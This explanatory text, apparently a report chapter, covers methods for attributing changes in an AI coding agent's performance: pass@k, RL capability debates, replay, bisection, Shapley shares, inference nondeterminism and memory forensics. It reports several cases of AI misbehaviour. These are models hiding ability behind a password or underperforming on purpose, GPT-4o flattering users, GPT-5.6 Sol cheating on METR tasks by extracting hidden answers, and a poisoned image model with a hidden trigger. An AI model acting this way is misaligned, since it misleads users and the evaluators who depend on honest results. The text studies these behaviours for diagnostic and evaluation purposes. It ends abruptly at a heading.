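Here n is the number of attempts the evaluator made, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 - 56/252, or about 0.78. The shortcut 1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 gives about 0.67, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. The evaluator calculates pass@k for each task and averages the results.

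A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Automatic tests can do this for a repair, but somebody would have to read all 64 drafts of a legal opinion.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The provider in the June example may have trained its new model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers disagree over whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

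Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

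For example, suppose that in a set of 100 problems, the old model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 80 and no chance on the rest, while the new model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of 60 and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the new model would solve 36 per cent of the set on average and the old model 8 per cent, but with 256 attempts per problem the old model would solve 80 per cent and the new model 60 per cent.

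A model that attempts a mathematics problem hundreds of times might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised success at every number of attempts, so their conclusion applies only to reinforcement learning as it was then practised.

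#### The replies

Some researchers have replied by looking for tasks that the original model never solves. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images solved no mazes beyond a certain complexity in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10 per cent of mazes with two turns. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that training may first narrow the range of problems a model can solve and then widen it if training continues long enough, so both sides may be right about different stages of training.

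Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that a model's average score can fall even as it becomes able to solve some new problems. In training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds one time in eight, its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but can make the model's answers less varied. On two difficult benchmarks, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training data raised average pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt, only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems stopped being solvable. When Chen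 and colleagues restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

Counts of newly solvable problems need some caution because problems can enter or leave the "solvable" group by luck. A model with a 0.3 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 46 per cent of the time. The restricted training is better evidence because it changed the overall rate.

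For agents that use tools, Zhai and colleagues also vary how many times the agent may use its tool in each attempt. They tested 100 questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts, the trained agent gained five questions that the original could not solve and lost one that the original could. They call this a substantial expansion, but if each agent were equally likely to win a disagreement, six disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, which were left out of the training, the agent gained three and lost three. Their comparison with an agent trained to imitate expert examples is stronger. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator could not, and failed one that the imitator solved. Chance alone would produce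 a split at least that uneven about 2 per cent of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with problems that a model never solves. A common method scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward - average reward) / spread of rewards

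If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai and colleagues supplied worked solutions to a few problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues about stronger models' solutions, since some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher's solutions.

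Part of the disagreement is over what "new capability" means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts a model as having a new capability when it becomes able to reliably combine steps it could already do separately, even if it has learned no new facts. Someone who reserves the term for a wholly new kind of reasoning would call the same result better reliability.

The replies make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning never adds ability, though the experiments mostly used small open models and may not apply to the largest commercial ones. An investigator can avoid part of this dispute by reporting success rates for both one attempt and many. If the old agent matches the new one when both have 64 attempts, the update probably made an existing ability more reliable. There is stronger evidence that the update added an ability if the old agent still fails.

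### Abilities that the old version did not show

Repeated attempts won't reveal an ability if something keeps the model from ever using it. The old agent may refuse the task, as some agents did in the cybersecurity puzzles that Dubois and colleagues examined. It may perform below its ability, either deliberately or because it learned in training to imitate weaker work. Or nobody may have found the right prompt.

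*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a dictionary. In the June case, asking the agent to check related files would be reasonable, but naming the faulty lines would do much of the agent's task.

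To test ways of finding hidden abilities, the researchers trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a programming model with 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning these models without the password.

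On tasks that called for long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one group of problems also improved performance on others, which suggests that the fine-tuning released an existing ability rather than teaching each answer. Poor demonstrations limited the recovery, however many there were. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could recognise good answers and the weak answers it started from were good enough.

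Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden the ability themselves, so they knew it was there. An investigator doesn't know whether the old agent has a hidden ability, and fine-tuning is least reliable when nobody can provide good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it. If the old agent succeeds after a few demonstrations on other kinds of fault, it probably had the ability already. If it still fails, the investigator can say only that these methods didn't bring the ability out.

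The harness can also hide an ability. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an AI system must learn to play without instructions. Scores compare the system's efficiency with a human's. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages in long games.

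OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with the same weights, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in high scores, but the explanation is plausible because the model had learned to work with its earlier reasoning available. An investigator who compared an old model on the first harness with a new model on the second could have mistaken the difference for an improvement in the weights.

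### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

Sometimes an update mainly changes what a model tends to do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The logs for those days would therefore include responses from three configurations: the earlier model, the new model, and the new model with a revised prompt.

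The earlier GPT-4o could presumably have written flattering answers on request, so the unwanted flattery after the update reflected a change in propensity rather than capability. The update included several changes, among them a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes had together weakened the main reward, which had previously limited flattery.

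OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. User approval is also a poor measure of such an update, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company in the June example would face the same problem if it counted a repair as successful whenever an employee accepted it, because an agent that described its work more persuasively could raise the success rate without repairing more faults.

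### One model, several scores

When a model cheats on a test, its score depends heavily on how the evaluator counts the cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model that it had tested on the same harness. The estimate varied enormously with the treatment of those attempts:

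| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling the cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, although METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

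An investigator comparing two versions of an agent should check both for cheating, then compare their results twice, once counting cheating as success and once not. If the new version does better only when cheating counts as success, it may have improved at exploiting the tests without improving at repairing code.

The harness caused a similar problem in September 2026, when ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

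ARC Prize reports both because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a misleading comparison that had spread widely, including through The Next Web's own coverage. The comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. Sol's 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's July experiment can't be compared with Astra's 99.9 per cent, because it came from the public games and OpenAI's own software, while Astra's scores came from a set of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish in full.

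The effect of Astra's reasoning effort on its score also depended on the harness. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, but only from 98.0 to 98.6 per cent on the Provider Adapter. Scores that close to 100 per cent leave almost no room for improvement, so an investigator comparing Astra with a successor on the Provider Adapter would need harder tasks.

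## Testing which change was responsible

June's agent was 16 percentage points ahead of May's in the paired comparison, but the comparison didn't show which change was responsible. To find the cause, an investigator has to change one part while keeping the others the same, or find users for whom only one part changed.

### Rollback

In a rollback, the company restores the old version of one part of the running system and checks whether the success rate falls. If it removes the test runner and the rate drops from 46 to 39 per cent, the test runner was probably responsible for some of the gain.

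This assumes that nothing else affecting the results, such as the difficulty of the faults, changes at the same time. Companies also tend to start an inquiry after an unusually good week, and the next week will probably be worse even if nobody rolls anything back. Switching the part off and on several times at random guards against both problems. Suppose the company withdraws the test runner on four days chosen at random out of eight. If the test runner made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that those were the four worst days.

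A rollback can also leave some of the new version's effects in place. While the agent had the test runner, it may have written notes about common faults, which it can still read after the administrator withdraws the tool. The success rate would then fall too little, so the company would underestimate the test runner's effect. Restoring the old memory files as well would prevent this.

In an emergency, developers often roll back several changes at once. When OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery, it began restoring the old model less than a day after changing the system prompt, which left little time to measure the new prompt's effect on its own.

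### Replay

A replay gives the old and new versions the same recorded tasks, and the investigator can repeat it many times without disturbing customers.

The investigator has to assume that the preserved version is the one that ran and that the record contains everything it received. If the record leaves out a memory file, the old agent may fail in the replay only because it lacks a note it had in May.

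Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a single question because the agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. If the recorded agent opened file A but the replayed agent asks for file B, the trace contains no reply to that request. An investigator who has a working copy of the company's code from May can let the agent continue and see whether it completes the repair. Otherwise, they can give both versions the trace up to a certain step and compare what each does next, but this doesn't show which repair would have succeeded.

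Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a firm deploying another company's model can replay a case only against the components it can access. The company in the June example would therefore need the provider's help to replay a case against the old weights.

### Removing one part at a time

The investigator starts with the complete June system, removes the test runner and runs the test tasks, then puts the test runner back and repeats the tasks with something else removed. Researchers call this method ablation. Anthropic used it on the system prompt of Claude Code in 2026.

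Ablation is reliable only if the rest of the system works normally without the missing part, and often it doesn't. If June's prompt instructs the agent to run the tests before finishing, an agent without a test runner may waste much of its allotted computation on calls that fail. It could then do worse than an agent that never had such an instruction, which would make the test runner look more important than it was. Ablation can also make the test runner look less important than it was, because an agent that relied on it in June may write its own test script when it can't find the usual tool. Reading a few traces from each reduced system is usually enough to notice either problem.

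### Users whom the update has not yet reached

If an update reaches some users earlier than others, those still waiting for it show what would have happened without it. Suppose half the company's teams get the test runner on 10 June and the rest have to wait until 24 June. Between those dates, the early teams' success rate is 41 per cent, up from 30 before 10 June, while the waiting teams' rate is 32 per cent, up from 28. The estimated effect of the test runner is the difference between the two changes:

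effect = (41 - 30) - (32 - 28) = 7 points

The waiting teams gained 4 points without the tool, so the tool can't have caused their gain. The cause may be the provider's new weights, which reached everybody on 11 June.

This method assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Assigning teams at random makes that more likely. If teams volunteer for early access, the keenest teams may be the ones that volunteer, and they may also be learning to write better fault reports. The method can underestimate the effect if the waiting teams benefit indirectly, for example because the agent keeps one memory for the whole company and reuses notes from the early teams' repairs.

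The estimate is also less precise than a simple comparison because it combines four uncertain rates. With 550 independent repairs per group in each period, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 points either way, so chance could explain the whole effect.

### Searching a long list of changes

Testing each change separately takes a lot of work when there are many. Suppose the provider made 64 changes to its serving software between May and June, one after another, and kept a copy of every intermediate version. The investigator knows that the agent fails before change 1 and succeeds after change 64, and can find the responsible change by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the list of changes.

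The first test uses the version that includes changes 1 to 32. If it succeeds, the responsible change is among those 32, and if it fails, the change is among the other 32. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests narrow the 64 changes down to one. If change 50 is responsible, the investigator tests versions 32, 48, 56, 52, 50 and 49, in that order. Many programmers search for bugs this way, and the version-control program Git has a command for it.

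#### When the tests are noisy

Six tests are enough only if each gives a reliable answer. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time with one version and 38 per cent with another will often succeed with the worse version and fail with the better one, so each test has to consist of many attempts. A standard formula for the number of independent attempts per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₂ - p₁)²

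Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent. With rates of 0.30 and 0.38, the formula gives about 550 attempts per version.

Even that does not make the search reliable. At 80 per cent power, a test misses a real difference one time in five, and after one wrong result the search stays in the wrong half of the list. If the responsible change is equally likely to be anywhere in the list and the errors are independent, six such tests find it only about half the time. An investigator who already knows the two rates can do better by making 750 attempts with each version and checking whether the result is above or below 34 per cent. Each test is then wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and the search takes 4,500 attempts and succeeds about 94 per cent of the time.

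#### When changes interact

Bisection also assumes that one change is responsible. Suppose the agent improves only when it has both a new way of reading files (change 12) and a longer time limit (change 50). No version before change 50 shows the improvement, so bisection identifies only the time limit. It finds whichever necessary change came last, so it would have identified only the file reader if the engineers had made the two changes in the opposite order.

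The search can go wrong even without such an interaction. If change 10 improves the agent, change 30 accidentally undoes the improvement and change 50 restores it, the investigator runs the same six tests as before and never learns about change 10. If eight changes each add one point, the search ends at whichever one raises the rate past the cut-off. The investigator can check the result by applying only the suspected change to the original version. If the agent doesn't improve, the change works only in combination with something else.

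### Dividing the gain among three changes

When changes depend on one another, the investigator can test every combination. Suppose three parts of the June agent changed: the weights (M), the test runner (T) and the reasoning budget (B), which the reasoning effort setting controls. The prompt stays the same throughout. Each part has an old and a new version, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations:

| New parts | Success rate |
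|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| M | 32% |
| T | 33% |
| B | 36% |
| M and T | 36% |
| M and B | 39% |
| T and B | 41% |
| M, T and B | 46% |

All three changes together add 16 points. Separately, they add 2, 3 and 6 points, a total of 11. The other 5 points appear only when the changes are combined, perhaps because an agent with a larger reasoning budget can make more use of the test results. The total is 22 points if the changes are instead removed from the full system one at a time. Removing the new weights lowers the score by 5 points, removing the test runner by 7 and removing the larger budget by 10.

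The effect of each part therefore depends on which other parts are already there. If the investigator starts with the May agent and adds the new parts one by one, there are six possible orders:

| Order of addition | Gain from M | Gain from T | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, T, B | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| M, B, T | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| T, M, B | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| T, B, M | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B, M, T | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| B, T, M | 5 | 5 | 6 |
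| Average | 3.3 | 4.8 | 7.8 |

Every row adds up to 16, including the averages in the bottom row, which are 20/6, 29/6 and 47/6 before rounding. These averages are called Shapley shares, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

Shapley's method gives each part what it adds alone and divides joint gains equally among the parts that produce them. The weights and test runner produce 1 extra point as a pair, the weights and budget produce 1, the test runner and budget produce 2, and all three together produce 1 more. The weights add 2 points alone, so they get 2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 3.3 points. The test results don't require dividing joint gains equally, though doing so seems fair.

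The new weights added 5 points when added last and 2 when added first, so the provider could truthfully claim 5 and the company could truthfully answer 2. How much was due to the model therefore depends on the convention used to divide the credit. Another possible convention is to follow the actual order of events, but in the June case that order is only partly known. The test runner arrived on 10 June and the weights on 11 June, but nobody logged when the reasoning effort changed. If it changed before the weights arrived, the weights get 5 points, and if it changed after, they get 3.

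Most practical decisions don't need such a division. For example, the company may only need to know that it would lose 7 points by removing the test runner, or that the new weights alone would have improved the May agent by 2 points.

The experiment requires many attempts, though. With 550 independent attempts for each of the eight combinations, the investigator would need 4,400, and the estimate of the weights' share would still have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Telling 32 per cent from 30 would take about 8,400 attempts per version. Using the same tasks for every combination narrows the margins, as in the paired comparison. But each additional part tested doubles the number of combinations, and some may not run, for example because the old model doesn't accept the new reasoning setting.

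### Why a replay may not repeat the original run

Most of these experiments rely on rerunning old versions. Even with the right version, the result can differ from the original for several reasons.

#### Random choices

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and in an agent, one different word early on can lead to a different plan. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect with 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token.

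In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 36. These numbers fit a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the usual rule that halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

Scores on a single task can vary far more from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An investigator who ran each model on that task only once could have concluded that either one was much better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeated independent runs before claiming a difference, and warns against choosing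 the best run after seeing the results.

#### Arithmetic that depends on other users

Results can vary even at temperature zero, when no random choice remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to changes in server load.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) - 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ - 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software may add numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one. The next-token probabilities then differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and all the later text depends on which token is chosen.

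Thinking Machines Lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, so that they added numbers in the same order for every batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were the same.

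*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or type of graphics processors could also alter a model's answers and accuracy, especially for reasoning models. A replay on newer machines may therefore differ from the original even if the investigator has the right weights.

#### The cost and limits of deterministic inference

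Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same request always gives the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds on a test with a smaller model, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, later reduced the slowdown from about 62 to 34 per cent.

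Other papers found batch-invariant kernels too slow for busy servers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56 per cent. LLM-42 instead generates all text at normal speed, then checks only the requests that need determinism and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) found that matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower with batch-invariant kernels. Most ordinary kernels give the same result whenever the batch has the same shape, so CoRun pads small batches to a fixed shape.

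Existing deterministic modes don't cover every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, by checking whether the model's raw scores for the next token were identical to the last bit. They varied the batch, how the server divided up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations. They also compared text the model generated token by token with the same text processed all at once.

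That last comparison is especially relevant to replay, because an agent writes its trace one token at a time, but a server replaying the trace reads much of it at once. On a Llama model, one of SGLang's two tested attention methods matched in only 3 of 384 such comparisons, while the other matched in all 384. On a Gemma model, both programs' deterministic modes had mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that it should, given certain assumptions about the underlying software. Vosti was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

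Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, and that a deterministic system can still give wrong answers. Their definition of determinism also holds the weights and the platform fixed. A deterministic replay can therefore reliably reproduce a run only if the original was deterministic too. If the company's agent ran in June on an ordinary server, probably nobody knows the size of every batch that included its requests. Repeating an identical run 550 times also gives no more evidence about the success rate than running it once. To test a cause, the investigator still has to vary the tasks or the random choices.

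#### Changed websites and tools

An agent's results also depend on programs and documents outside it. Gruber and Hilgert give this as one reason why identical inputs may not leave identical traces.

Suppose the company replays the May agent in August with internet access. An outside package it uses may have changed, so a repair that worked in May now fails. Or somebody may have posted a solution to the same fault in July, so the May agent finds it and looks as capable as the June agent. Recorded copies of the websites and packages prevent both problems, as long as they include everything the agent requests.

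If there are no such copies, the investigator can run both versions during the same hours with the same tools. Changes in the outside world then affect both versions, so the comparison is still fair. But it shows how the versions compare in August, and the difference in May may have been larger or smaller.

#### Retired models

After the provider retires the May model, the company can no longer run it at all. The provider may still have the weights and be willing to run the company's tasks, but the company then has to trust that it used the right version and settings. (Companies that use open-weight models can avoid this by keeping a copy.)

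Saved outputs are the next best evidence. The company can apply June's tests to repairs that the agent made in May to see whether looser scoring explains the gain. But it can't give the old agent more attempts, a better prompt or a test runner, so it can't test what the old weights could have done under June's conditions. An investigator could also build a substitute model that imitates the saved answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this among the options for outsiders, but note that researchers still lack a way to say how uncertain the findings are.

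### Recovering a model from memory

Some systems keep adjusting their weights after delivery, so the manufacturer may never have had a copy of the version that was running at the time. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) introduces AiP, a tool that recovers such a model from the memory of the machine running it.

The investigator copies the machine's main memory and then the memory of its graphics processor, where the weights usually are. The graphics processor's memory holds long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer of the model ends and the next begins. AiP finds a description of the model in main memory and reads from it the layers, their shapes and the addresses of their weights. It uses the description to locate the weights and discard leftover data. It then builds an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and fills in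 the recovered numbers.

AiP recovered all 30 models in the test, which covered five types of model on three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main programming frameworks. The largest had 94.6 million weights. Recovery took from just over a minute to almost six hours, and each recovered model was as accurate on test data as the original.

The tool can also help date a change in the weights. Oygenblik and colleagues took ten snapshots, five minutes apart, of two image-recognition models that were still learning. Before the fifth snapshot, they began adding poisoned training data, which taught the models to misread any road sign carrying a particular mark. In the recovered copies, the attack almost never worked in the fourth snapshot and worked at least 97 per cent of the time in the fifth. Accuracy on ordinary signs hardly changed, so a log of the models' accuracy would not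 have revealed the attack. The attack still worked after the researchers stopped adding poisoned data.

AiP requires a complete copy of the memory, which secure hardware may prevent, and knowledge of the framework's internal layout. The copy must also date from the right time, because a memory image taken after the June update is unlikely to contain the May weights unless the server still had the old version loaded.

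AiP recovers a model's weights and structure but not its program code, so it can't run a model with custom layers. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, ZEN, that also recovers the code from memory. ZEN finds the most similar model in a library of known ones and patches that model's code to match the recovered version.

The researchers tested ZEN on seven well-known models and 14 customised ones, and it identified the correct base model and produced a working copy in all 21 cases. The obvious alternative, exporting the recovered weights and structure to a standard file format, failed for 13 of the 14 customised models. The largest model tested was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 85 times as many as AiP's largest. For the Llama models, the researchers lacked the original test data and judged by hand whether the text from 100 samples was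 reasonable. This is weaker evidence of an exact recovery than the matching accuracy scores for the image models.

ZEN works only with systems written in Python, and it needs an untampered memory image and a suitable base model in its library. It identifies the base model by comparing structure and code, without using the values of the weights. If the provider in the June case had retrained its model without changing the design, ZEN would match the May and June versions to the same base model. The investigator would have to compare the recovered weights directly to find out whether they had changed.

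## An outside log analysis compared with the developer's findings

In early 2026, many users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained that it had become worse. An outside analysis of logs attributed this to a reduction in the model's reasoning. Anthropic disputed part of that analysis, then traced the complaints to three changes it had made. Although the agent got worse in this case, the steps for finding the cause from records are the same when an agent improves.

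### The analysis on GitHub

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, opened a public bug report titled *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* on Claude Code's GitHub page. Ben Vanik posted a longer version with the same figures on his own account, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Vanik's version covers 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

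The main measure is how many files the agent read for each edit it made. An agent that edits without reading is more likely to break the surrounding code.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
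| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first two rows come from recorded tool calls, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. But the table only describes what the agent did, not how often its code worked.

#### Estimating hidden reasoning

The text of Claude's reasoning began to disappear from the session files on 5 March and was gone by 12 March. Each reasoning block still had a signature, a long string of characters. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna identifies the signature as the encrypted reasoning.

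In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so a straight line accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation in text length. The analysis used this relationship to estimate the length of hidden reasoning, at about 0.38 characters of text per character of signature. The method works only if the relationship stayed the same after the text disappeared, which nobody outside Anthropic could check. Anthropic sends users only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis probably estimated the length of the summaries.

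By this estimate, the median block was about 2,200 characters long between 30 January and 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

#### The proposed cause

According to the analysis, hiding the text "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality. Complaints came on 8 March, the day the share of hidden blocks passed one half. The analysis suggests that Anthropic had cut the amount of reasoning and that hiding the text kept users from noticing. But by its own estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by 67 per cent in late February, when all of the text was still visible.

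It also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times, because the estimates varied more from hour to hour after 8 March. The evidence is thin. The highest hourly figure comes from only 13 blocks, and reasoning was shorter in evenings and nights combined than in working hours.

### Whose logs they were

The longer version suggests that the figures came from one person, although TechRadar described them as the company's analysis and Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* credited Laurenzo's team. Vanik introduces the longer version as based on "my extensive data", and the text refers throughout to a single user with one subscription. Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the figures don't include those experiences. A decline in one person's logs could also come from a change in his projects or in how he worked.

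Vanik says that Claude produced the report. If Claude had become as unreliable as the report claims, its arithmetic needed careful checking. Some of the figures don't agree. For example, the report gives 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The request count is probably incomplete, so the reported 80-fold increase between February and March is unreliable.

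The report also relies on a stop hook, a script that searched the agent's messages for phrases such as "should I continue?" and made it carry on working when it found one. The report says that the hook fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, though the daily counts add up to 176 and the counts by category to 149. But Vanik wrote the hook in response to the behaviour it was meant to catch, and added each phrase after a specific incident. If the hook didn't exist in February, it couldn't have fired then. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison, though still biased towards phrases that Vanik noticed later.

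#### The missing baseline

Vanik writes that Claude had deleted his January logs, which held most of his work. He remembered January as normal, but without those logs the detailed comparison has to start on 30 January.

The baseline was small. The 72 edits to unread files in the first period were 6.2 per cent of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160. The same calculation gives about 14,900 for 8 to 23 March. The baseline was also unstable, since the agent made 21.8 reads per edit in the last days of January and 6.3 the following week.

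The model changed as well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so at least the January part of the baseline must come from an older model. Vanik's work also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and sub-agents made 26 per cent of the requests. The March tasks may have needed less reading per edit. With the January logs, he could have measured how much the ratio varied from week to week before these changes.

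### Anthropic's first reply

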